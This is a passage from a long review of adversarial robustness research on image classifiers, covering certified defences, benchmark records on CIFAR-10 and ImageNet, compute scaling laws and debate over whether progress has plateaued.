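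One such design, the ℓ∞-distance network, uses neurons that output the largest difference between any input and its stored value, plus an offset. With inputs 0.5 and 0.2, stored values 0.1 and 0.4 and no offset, the differences are 0.4 and 0.2, so the output is 0.4. If an attacker moves each input by up to 0.03, the output stays between 0.37 and 0.43. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues generalised this in SortNet, whose neurons sort such differences by size and take a weighted sum of them.

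### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, described a third method, which works with any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Changing the image slightly makes little difference to the overall collection of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the top class wins with probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified ℓ2 radius is

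radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula conservatively assigns all the remaining probability to one rival class. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 increases the radius to 1.16, and at p = 0.5 the radius is zero. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which tends to lower p.

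Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate a lower limit for it from as many as 100,000 noisy copies of one image. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability, typically 99.9%. Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, researchers can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) write in *LipNeXt* that the computation required has confined most evaluations to 1,000 images or fewer.

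Smoothing is of little use for the usual ℓ∞ benchmark, so its records are for ℓ2 perturbations. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that the largest ℓ∞ radius smoothing can usefully certify shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pixel values in the image.

### The ℓ∞ record on CIFAR-10

The main results at 8/255 come from MTL-IBP and AD-CERT. MTL-IBP, from 2024, trains on a weighted average of the adversarial training loss and the interval bound propagation (IBP) loss. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, also uses IBP but replaces the adversarial loss with one that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained network.

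| Year of result | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| 2022 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, retrained by Mao and colleagues | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |

The RobustBench model with 32.24% provable accuracy is also a CROWN-IBP network, trained on a different schedule from the one that reached 33.06%.

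The best result from IBP-based methods is 35.84%, less than three points higher than in 2019. SortNet scored more than four points above that in 2022. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for this setting and leaves the setting out of a comparison of recent gains. The record was already rising before SortNet. An improved version of IBP reached 34.97% in 2021, and ℓ∞-distance networks also set new records on several datasets. Nobody seems to have improved on SortNet's result in the four years since.

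SortNet's advantage disappears at smaller limits. At 2/255, it certifies 56.94% of CIFAR-10 test images, while AD-CERT certifies 65.08%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SortNet certifies 18.18% at 1/255 and AD-CERT certifies 28.19%. The best CIFAR-10 result at 2/255 has risen by about 11 points since 2019, when CROWN-IBP certified 53.97%, so the slowdown at 8/255 does not extend to all ℓ∞ certification.

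Even 40.39% is about 33 points below the best empirical robust accuracy at 8/255. Melis and colleagues' results help explain this gap. The adversarially trained network that AD-CERT imitates has an accuracy of 73.55% on clean images and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The AD-CERT network has the same architecture, and the verifier certifies 35.84% of the images, but its clean accuracy is almost 20 points lower and its accuracy under AutoAttack is about five points lower, at 36.69%.

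A better verifier could raise the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy by less than a percentage point, because attacks show that its true robust accuracy is at most 36.69%. Larger gains at 8/255 will have to come from networks that are more robust and still easy to verify.

### How much of the progress was better tuning?

Comparisons between certified training methods have often been unfair because researchers usually copied older methods' scores from the original papers, where the methods had less tuning and weaker verifiers. Mao and colleagues retrained IBP, CROWN-IBP and four newer methods with the same network design and verifier, and with carefully tuned settings. They also corrected two common errors in batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values during training.

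The table compares IBP with the best newer method in each setting, first using published results and then results after retraining. The published IBP figures come from an improved version of IBP from 2021. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Setting | IBP, published | Best newer, published | Lead | IBP, retrained | Best newer, retrained | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.62% | 0.52 | 93.80% | 93.95% | 0.15 |
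| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.44% | 0.47 | 35.28% | 35.41% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 63.24% | 10.39 | 55.99% | 64.41% | 8.42 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 26.09% | 8.22 | 19.82% | 27.73% | 7.91 |

In the first two settings, where the limits are large, the newer methods lose more than two thirds of their lead. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their remaining lead is 13 test images out of 10,000. On MNIST, Mao and colleagues report that IBP's certified error was 8.15% higher than the best newer method's in the published figures, but only 2.48% higher after retraining. At the two smaller limits, the newer methods keep most of their lead, so they are a real improvement there.

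The history of IBP supports the same conclusion. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the original 32.04% depended on an additional adversarial training loss, and without it IBP certified only 27.09%. Mao and colleagues' version reaches 35.28%, with a different network, better initial parameter values, batch normalisation and more tuning. These changes to the oldest method added about eight points to the 27.09% at 8/255. AD-CERT, the best of the newer IBP-based methods, adds only another 0.56 points.

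The methods also fail on many of the same images. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 452 could not be certified at a limit of 0.3 for a network trained with any of the six certified training methods. If the methods failed independently, we would expect about zero such images. Some images are evidently hard for all six methods, which may be one reason switching methods gains so little.

### The ℓ2 record

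Progress under ℓ2 has been steadier. The table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit, at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The figures come from Hu and colleagues and from *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025).

| Year | No synthetic data | With synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 58.3% | – |
| 2021 | 63.0% | – |
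| 2022 | 64.4% | – |
| 2023 | 64.8% or 65.8% | 70.0% |
| 2024 | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 2025 | 70.6% | 78.3% |
| 2026 | 73.2% | 81.7% |

The two papers give different figures for the same 2023 model. Hu and colleagues start their comparison from a 2021 network that scored 61.4%, but another network from that year scored slightly higher.

Synthetic data again accounts for much of the gain. A 256-million-parameter network from Hu and colleagues rose from 73.2% to 79.2% with synthetic images added, and doubling its size raised this to 81.7%. Without the synthetic images, further increases in size raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

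The 2026 results are from LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues designed to make very large Lipschitz networks practical. Ordinary training adds an update to each weight matrix, which usually makes an orthogonal matrix no longer orthogonal. Earlier networks avoided this by computing the orthogonal matrix from other parameters, which is slow. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by a second one that is very nearly orthogonal. Because each training step is small, a few matrix multiplications are enough to compute this second matrix. A correction after every pass through the data removes the error that builds up.

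LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, the operations that normally combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts that move some of the network's internal values one position up, down, left or right. Hu and colleagues proved that if a convolution acts on one channel at a time, wraps around at the image's edges and preserves all ℓ2 distances, it can only be a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Using shifts directly therefore loses little and is much faster.

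The benefits are clearest on ImageNet, where earlier Lipschitz networks had fewer than 100 million parameters and LipNeXt has up to two billion. Certified accuracy rose from 14.2% to 22.4% at a radius of 1, and from 35.0% (LiResNet) to 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. However, BRONet, a 2025 network, had already reached 40.7% at the smaller radius with synthetic data, so LipNeXt improved that record by only half a point. LipNeXt used no synthetic data, and it scored 3.6 points higher than the best earlier network also trained without synthetic data.

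Certified accuracy on ImageNet shows no sign yet of levelling off as networks get wider. When Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times as wide, its certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 ImageNet classes rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, and the last increase in width added almost as much as any before it. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 brought no gain.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been smaller at larger radii. At 108/255, the best result without synthetic data is 49.0%, from a 2022 network, while the best LipNeXt model reaches 45.9%. The 2022 network's advantage comes with much lower clean accuracy, 71.6% compared with 81.5% for LipNeXt. With synthetic data, LipNeXt raised the best result at this radius from 54.5% to 55.8%, a smaller gain than at 36/255.

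### Smoothing on ImageNet

Randomised smoothing certifies about twice as many ImageNet images as LipNeXt at radius 1. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported 37% at that radius and 49% at radius 0.5. Salman and colleagues then raised the radius 1 figure to 45.0% by adding adversarial training, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. The comparison slightly favours smoothing because its certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

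The next large gain came from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used one to clean each noisy copy of an image before an ordinary classifier labelled it. They certified 71% of images at radius 0.5 and 54% at radius 1, without training either model for robustness.

Two recent papers do not clearly improve on this. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than those using diffusion models but certifies fewer images. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at radius 1.5, at least 2.1 points above every method it was compared with. Carlini and colleagues had already reached 38%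 at that radius.

The smoothing record has risen a good deal since 2019, but it is uncertain how much of the rise came from better methods. Mao and colleagues point out that smoothing papers differ in their networks, training, settings and noise, and nobody has retrained them all on equal terms as *CTBENCH* did for ℓ∞. The tests also use only 1,000 images, so a difference of one percentage point is ten images.

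### Comparing scores across norms

LipNeXt's 81.7% and SortNet's 40.39% are both certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, but LipNeXt's is for an ℓ2 limit of 36/255 and SortNet's is for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. These limits allow very different attacks. The largest change within the ℓ∞ limit has an ℓ2 size of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is about 12 times the ℓ2 limit. An attacker with the ℓ2 limit could change all 3,072 values in an image by only about 0.65/255 each, but could instead change a single value by 36/255, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

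Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested BRONet under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Its certified accuracy was 70.6% at the ℓ2 limit of 36/255. Under an ℓ∞ attack, its accuracy was 68.8% at 2/255 but 21.0% at 8/255. Networks trained with IBP for 8/255 scored about 35% in the same comparison, although their certified accuracy is only half of BRONet's ℓ2 figure.

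The radius matters as much as the norm. BRONet's certified accuracy falls from 70.6% at a radius of 36/255 to 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. All three radii are below 0.5 (about 127/255), the usual ℓ2 limit for empirical tests on CIFAR-10. The best empirical ℓ2 result, 86.06%, is for changes about three and a half times as large as those covered by LipNeXt's certified 81.7%, so the small gap between the two figures does not show that proven robustness has almost caught up with tested robustness.

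## What does each further point of robustness cost, and is there a ceiling?

On CIFAR-10, raising the record by one point has recently taken about two and a half times as much training computation. A formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their training runs implies that the computation needed for each point will keep rising and that accuracy will level off near 90%. The rise is well supported for current methods, but the ceiling is much less certain because it is extrapolated far beyond any model trained so far.

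### The price of recent gains

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For each image, ordinary training needs one forward pass, which runs the image through the network, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about three forward passes.

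Bartoldson and colleagues count the compute for adversarial training with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss as equal to 27 forward passes per image. Each PGD step needs a forward pass and a backward pass that takes less compute than usual, so ten steps account for 20. The attack needs the network's output on the clean image, which adds one, and the TRADES loss and its gradients add the remaining six. Ordinary training takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, so adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute per image.

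For the WideResNets in their experiments, the total is close to

operations = 7,822 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images, counting repeats. The record model has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, which gives about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Their smaller network, which scored 71.59%, used about 2.1 × 10²⁰. The record thus took about seven times as much computation for 2.12 more points, or two and a half times for each point. This is only one pair of models, but both used the same sources of synthetic images and sizes chosen with the same formula, so the comparison is fairly clean.

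Each further point of robustness on ImageNet has required a far smaller increase in computation. Wang, Li and colleagues' 71.0% model gained 11.3 points with about twelve times the computation, or about 25% more per point, compounded, although the data and training method also changed.

### The formula behind the ceiling

To predict how more compute would affect robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. Training used almost every image only once, so a larger dataset always meant new images.

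They also varied image quality by using seven versions of their image generators. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero would mean that the statistics match. Their generators' FIDs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

The main formula has one term for each limit on performance:

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

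L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Image quality enters through two of the constants:

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Poorer images raise the minimum loss and reduce how much additional images can lower it. The formula also predicted the losses well for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

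A second fit converts loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

For the record model, with images at the best quality of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. Their sum, 0.695, converts to a predicted accuracy of 73.6%, close to the 73.71% that the model scored under AutoAttack. (The formula predicts accuracy against 40 steps of PGD, which tends to be about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.) The last term is the floor, which makes up more than four fifths of the predicted loss and can't be reduced by a larger network or more images of that quality.

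The table extends the calculation, using the published constants and increasing the network and dataset by equal factors.

| Training operations | Accuracy with the best existing generator | Accuracy with perfect synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10²¹ (the record model) | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| 10 times as many | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| 100 times as many | 77.8% | 82.9% |
| 1,000 times as many | 79.2% | 84.5% |
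| 10³⁰ | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| No limit | 83.7% | 89.8% |

With the existing generator, the first tenfold increase adds 2.4 points, the next 1.8 and the next 1.4. The ceiling is about 84% with the best generator in the study, and near 90% only with perfect synthetic images.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 3,000 years of training on 25,000 high-end GPUs. The exact number means little, because accuracy rises so slowly at that scale that a small change in the target enormously changes the computation required. By the published constants, accuracy at 10³⁰ operations would be 88.7%, and a thousandth of that computation would give 87.3%.

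The height of the ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a version with a more elaborate data term, whose loss floor converts to a ceiling of about 87% instead of 90%. They also fitted a simple power law, which has no floor. For 10²⁵ operations on images from one existing generator, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 (about 88%), while the two formulas with floors predict 0.61 and 0.63 (about 80% and 79%). The power law's prediction is below the floor of about 0.56 in the other two formulas, so it would be impossible under either of them.

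### Can people label the attacked images?

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacks changed what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 of 10,000 images that their record model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked images.

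The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images they saw correctly on average. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its label comes from this figure.

A direct count gives a somewhat lower share. The team considered an image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had added features of another class, such as a bird or a deer. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

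A score of 74% should therefore be judged against a ceiling of about 90%, not 100%. Without the invalid images, the record model's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The model is about 17 points behind people with or without those images, so roughly two thirds of its 26 points of error are still due to the model.

The human study is small, and its estimate could be too high or too low. The participants also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered images, so the attacks did not cause all of their errors, but they might have mislabelled some of the 7,371 images they never saw. The share of invalid images may grow as models improve, because earlier research found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

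Human performance is also not a strict limit for machines. A classifier might recover the original label from traces that people miss, so the study does not prove that a score above 90% is impossible. Its agreement with the fitted ceiling is some evidence of a limit, but that ceiling moves by three points when the formula changes.

### A flatter curve and a failed reproduction

An earlier study found even smaller returns. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours. They varied the network size, loss function, number of attack steps and length of training, and trained with or without a million synthetic images. They then took the best AutoAttack score at each level of computation and fitted

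accuracy = C · (operations)^0.01

Under this formula, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, so a model at 60% would gain 1.4 points. Training it would use about nine times as much electricity. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that computation helps adversarial training much less than standard training, but they took the growth rates for standard training from earlier research and did not train standard models for comparison.

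Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce a leading result, the 63.58% that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2021 for a WideResNet-70-16 with a million synthetic images. With the same settings, they reached only 59.92%, even after carefully checking their code and those settings. They suspect that the leading methods depend on small details of the training setup.

This failure makes their own curve less reliable. Their runs span a hundredfold range of computation, over which the formula predicts a gain of less than three points, and the model that fell 3.66 points short is near the top of that range. If their smaller models came closer to what they could have achieved, the true curve is considerably steeper. They also report better returns with synthetic images than without, which fits the larger gains that Bartoldson and colleagues found with far more synthetic data.

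### What a new method would change

Both studies describe the effect of putting more resources into a particular method, so they can't predict what a better method would achieve. The runs behind Bartoldson and colleagues' formula cover about three orders of magnitude, up to roughly 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The estimate for human performance extends the curve by more than nine orders of magnitude. The formula has worked well near the data, since they used it to reach a record with about six times as much computation as the largest run in the fit.

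The computation needed to reach a given level of robustness can fall quickly. The model that Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce needed a WideResNet-70-16 to reach 63.58%. Two years later, Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 63.35% with a WideResNet-28-10, the same number of synthetic images and the same 400 passes through the data. Better synthetic images let them reach nearly the same score with a smaller network, which takes less than a seventh of the computation per pass.

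*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports a smaller saving in computation. Its method trains the classifier to make its internal values resemble those of the diffusion model that generated its synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, this raised a vision transformer's robustness from 71.31% to 72.03% while adding only about 4% to training time. At the recent rate of two and a half times the computation per point, a gain of that size would otherwise require almost twice the computation. On ImageNet, the method added between 0.65 and 2.4 points. These gains increase the robustness achievable with a given amount of computation, but not by enough to bring 90% within reach.

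Other researchers use extra computation when the model answers instead of during training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) studied this approach in models that reason step by step before answering. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reported that longer reasoning helped against many text attacks but lowered the success rate of image attacks only from 46% to 39%.

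McDonald and colleagues, whose team includes two of the researchers behind the scaling law, found that reasoning helps much more after adversarial training. They tested models that process both images and text on 200 attacked photographs. Reasoning raised accuracy from 62.0% to 73.0% for a model with extensive adversarial training. Two much larger models without adversarial training rose from 27.0% to 27.5% and from 13.0% to 18.0%, and neither gain was statistically significant by the paper's test. Inference-time computation therefore adds to adversarial training but does not yet replace it. The attacks were also weaker than the CIFAR-10 benchmark's, because they were made against other models.

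Some newer methods avoid adversarial training. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes networks based on oscillating units, which took about 1 to 4 × 10¹⁸ operations to train on a single GPU, less than a three-hundredth of the compute used to train the record model. However, the paper tests them with the version of AutoAttack meant for models that involve randomness, and RobustBench bars such models.

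Such models warrant caution. Huang and colleagues re-examined a defence that takes little compute, which uses a diffusion model's internal values and adds random noise to each image. Its reported accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.0%, but an attack that averaged gradients over the random noise cut this to 17.3%.

Larger training sets and models also help outside the usual threat model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks could change pixels by any amount and included geometric masks and changes of artistic style. Attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often with ten times as many training images, and about 13 points less often with ten times as many parameters. The larger models also tended to have more data, so these simple figures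 do not fully separate the two effects. The attacker knew nothing about the model, so the results are little help in estimating how much data or model size it takes to resist AutoAttack.

In text classification, larger models have needed less compute for robustness relative to their original training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training language models needed before attacks on a spam classifier succeeded less than 10% of the time. The compute required rose with model size, but as a share of the original training compute it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Adversarial training therefore does not always require steeply rising compute. On CIFAR-10, though, no work from 2025 or 2026 has overturned the steep rise, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' model as first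 on the leaderboard in June 2026.

### What could a student do?

One gaming GPU can train a moderately robust CIFAR-10 model in an afternoon. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports training times for many methods on an Nvidia RTX 4090, using the small ResNet-18 network. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports a similar time for the larger ResNet-50, about 3.4 hours for 100 passes through the data with a 20-step attack.

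Huang and colleagues report that each pass for stronger models took about two minutes on four H100s, which are data-centre GPUs. The H100 figures in the table are that time multiplied by the number of passes. They are rough because they use the same two minutes for networks of different sizes.

| Model | AutoAttack accuracy | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, one-step attack | 48.41% | 0.9 hours on one RTX 4090 |
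| ResNet-18, TRADES with ten steps | 50.16% | 3.5 hours on one RTX 4090 |
| WideResNet-34-10, no synthetic images | 57.71% | 27 H100-hours |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million synthetic images | 64.09% | 53 H100-hours |
| Vision transformer, 20 million synthetic images | 67.68% | 67 H100-hours |
| Vision transformer, 50 million synthetic images | 72.03% | 267 H100-hours |

With one H100, a student could reach 64% in a little over two days and 72% in about eleven. An RTX 4090 would take longer. The student would not have to generate the synthetic images, because Wang, Pang and colleagues have released theirs.

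Bartoldson and colleagues' record run would take a single H100 about 40 days at the processor speed implied by their estimate of 3,000 years. Real training is usually much slower. The run would take about a year and a half at the speed implied by Huang and colleagues' training times for WideResNets.

Research also takes many runs besides the final one. Huang and colleagues estimate that their whole project, including evaluations and early experiments, used 6,000 GPU-hours, or about eight months on one GPU. A single run of a large model can also be slow on older hardware. One of Debenedetti and colleagues' longest runs took more than 16 days on four V100s, an earlier data-centre GPU, and they left out repeat runs and ImageNet because of the compute required.

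A student could still do original work on versions of the problem that need less compute. Using one RTX 4090, You and Lee improved most of the fast training methods they tested, often by one or two points. A student could also train without additional images, and the 57.71% in the table is within half a point of the best leaderboard result of that kind. But those results have hardly improved since 2020, and a student with one GPU can reproduce only some of the larger gains from synthetic data and longer training.

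## Who called it a plateau, and what did they mean?

In July 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many published defences, told a meeting of AI alignment researchers that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had plateaued. (Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend.) Other researchers made similar complaints between 2018 and 2026, but not all meant the same thing. Someone who calls the field stuck may mean that robust accuracy is low, that it rises slowly, that the papers add little understanding, or that the problem matters little in practice. Carlini mainly meant that scores were low and had stopped rising quickly.

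### The record of broken defences

Much of the frustration goes back to defences that failed soon after publication. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers had reported high robustness against an attacker with the complete model. Seven of the defences relied on gradients that gave an attack no useful direction, which stops the usual search for adversarial examples but doesn't remove them. Athalye and colleagues partially broke one of the seven and completely broke the other six, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. These figures are for the defences without the adversarial training that some of the papers added.

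The other two defences were versions of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' model still classified 47% of images correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues did not overturn any claim in its paper. The other model classified 15% correctly when attacks could change the images by only about half the usual limit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (July 2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences, including those from ICLR 2018, that later attacks had shown to be weaker than first reported.

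Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then tested thirteen newer defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and broke all of them. Most added no robustness, and several that included adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

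This happened even though testing had improved. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers in 2017 tried an adaptive attack, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But these attacks were too weak, often because researchers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence.

Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that illustrated distinct ideas and skipped any they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. All thirteen defences they chose failed, but a sample chosen this way does not give an estimate of how often defences fail. They reported the result for every defence they had chosen, so they did not select the thirteen for having failed.

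These failures help explain why so many papers produced so little progress. Researchers were proposing alternatives to adversarial training, and nearly all of those in these two studies added little or nothing. The failures did not cause the record curve to flatten, however, because the models that have held the CIFAR-10 record all used adversarial training.

### Carlini's view in 2020 and 2022

Carlini (2020) wrote about the thirteen defences in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* on 20 February 2020. He had expected to find that the field had "undeniably" improved since 2018, but he reported that the new defences failed in essentially the same way as the old ones. Many of the papers argued at length that their defences did not simply make gradients useless to an attacker, but in every such case that was all the defence did.

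Carlini gave three reasons why conferences kept accepting broken defences. Testing a defence properly is hard, especially for people without a security background. Each of the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had received between 50 and 100 defence papers, too many for the few reviewers who could judge the tests. And researchers who have spent six months on a defence have little reason to try hard to break it, because if they succeeded they would have nothing to publish. He also thought reviewers encouraged exaggeration by rejecting papers with modest claims, such as defending against a more restricted attacker.

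In the essay, Carlini complained that nobody learned anything new from the failures. He did not describe a plateau in scores, and he left open whether defences were improving. He wrote that he still believed in the research.

Two years later, Carlini was more positive about what researchers had learned. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”* (2022), he wrote that the field had gone from knowing nothing about what robustness means to understanding it, although a complete solution had proved very hard to find.

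### Two assessments from 2023

In March 2023 FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which described adversarial robustness as an area that had received a great deal of attention but made "only modest progress". The paper estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved later, and a 35% chance that nobody would ever solve it. It counted the problem as solved if attackers could no longer exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, which is a very different standard from a score on CIFAR-10.

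Some of the evidence in their essay was already out of date and understated recent progress. They described a defence with 43% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 as state of the art, but the RobustBench record was already almost 60%.

Debenedetti and colleagues were more favourable in December 2023, calling the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 71% over six years "significant progress". That is fair, since robust error fell by almost half. But more than half of the 27-point rise had come by the end of 2019, so someone who began watching in 2020 would have seen a much smaller improvement.

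Debenedetti and colleagues also considered the best models "far from satisfactory" and urged researchers to look for new methods instead of adding computation. They therefore agreed with Carlini that accuracy was too low, though they disagreed with him about how to describe its rise.

### The talk in Vienna

Carlini gave his talk at the Vienna Alignment Workshop, almost certainly on 21 July 2024. FAR.AI's account of the event, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), gives that date and places the workshop just before ICML, with 129 participants. A separate list of recordings, *Vienna Alignment Workshop*, dates his session 20 July. But the list also dates another talk from the same workshop to October, so its dates don't reliably show when people spoke.

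In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini (2024) presented his field as a warning. He showed the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack over time. When AutoAttack appeared in 2020, he said, progress looked roughly linear and the trend pointed to about 90% by 2024, which made him fairly optimistic. He said "We plateaued" when he showed the results since then.

He put the total at more than 9,000 papers in ten years. Few of them can have led to a new record, since RobustBench lists only 98 robust models for this benchmark. The total is better evidence of how much attention the subject attracted than of how many serious attempts failed to raise the score.

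Carlini also showed that the old problem with testing persisted. He took a defence with 92% clean accuracy that had appeared that year at a leading computer security conference. After he changed one character in the published evaluation code, its accuracy under attack was 5%. He found this especially worrying because researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about testing anything else in the field.

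Carlini suggested that one reason for the slow progress might be that researchers had picked too hard a problem by giving the attacker full access to the model and control over every pixel. He advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that required them to solve adversarial examples too. Asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, he said it might, because there are fewer possible inputs. But he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

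At the same workshop, Neel Nanda offered a more hopeful view of interpretability. According to FAR.AI's summary, he argued that researchers can reverse-engineer models to find the algorithms they have learned, and described a case where he had done it.

### Do the scores support Carlini?

A rough calculation with the RobustBench records gives a forecast close to Carlini's. He used a logit scale, which works with the logarithm of the odds and so cannot predict more than 100%. The odds are

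odds = accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

Mądry and colleagues' robust accuracy of 44.04%, from a 2017 paper, is equivalent to odds of 0.79. The 2019 record of 59.53% is equivalent to odds of 1.47, 1.87 times as high. If the odds had kept growing at that rate for another five years, they would have reached about 7.0 in 2024, equivalent to a robust accuracy of 88%.

The actual record in July 2024 was 73.71%, which Bartoldson and colleagues had published three months before the talk. That equals odds of 2.80, which is 1.91 times the 2019 figure. Measured by odds, researchers made about as much progress in those five years as in the previous two. Carlini was right that progress had slowed a lot. But a forecast based on the first few results was never very reliable, particularly since the 2019 record came from adding extra images to the training data.

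"Plateaued" was too strong a word for the whole period after 2020. The period of slowest progress had ended almost a year and a half before Carlini spoke. He also limited his claim to one problem, and the ImageNet record had roughly doubled since 2019.

The scores since the talk fit his description better. Neither leaderboard record has been beaten, and the best CIFAR-10 result published elsewhere is only about a point higher. This is weaker evidence of a technical limit than it looks, because a record can also last when fewer people try to beat it.

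### Warnings about language models

Two later papers, both first released in early 2025, used the history of image classifiers to warn researchers working on large language models.

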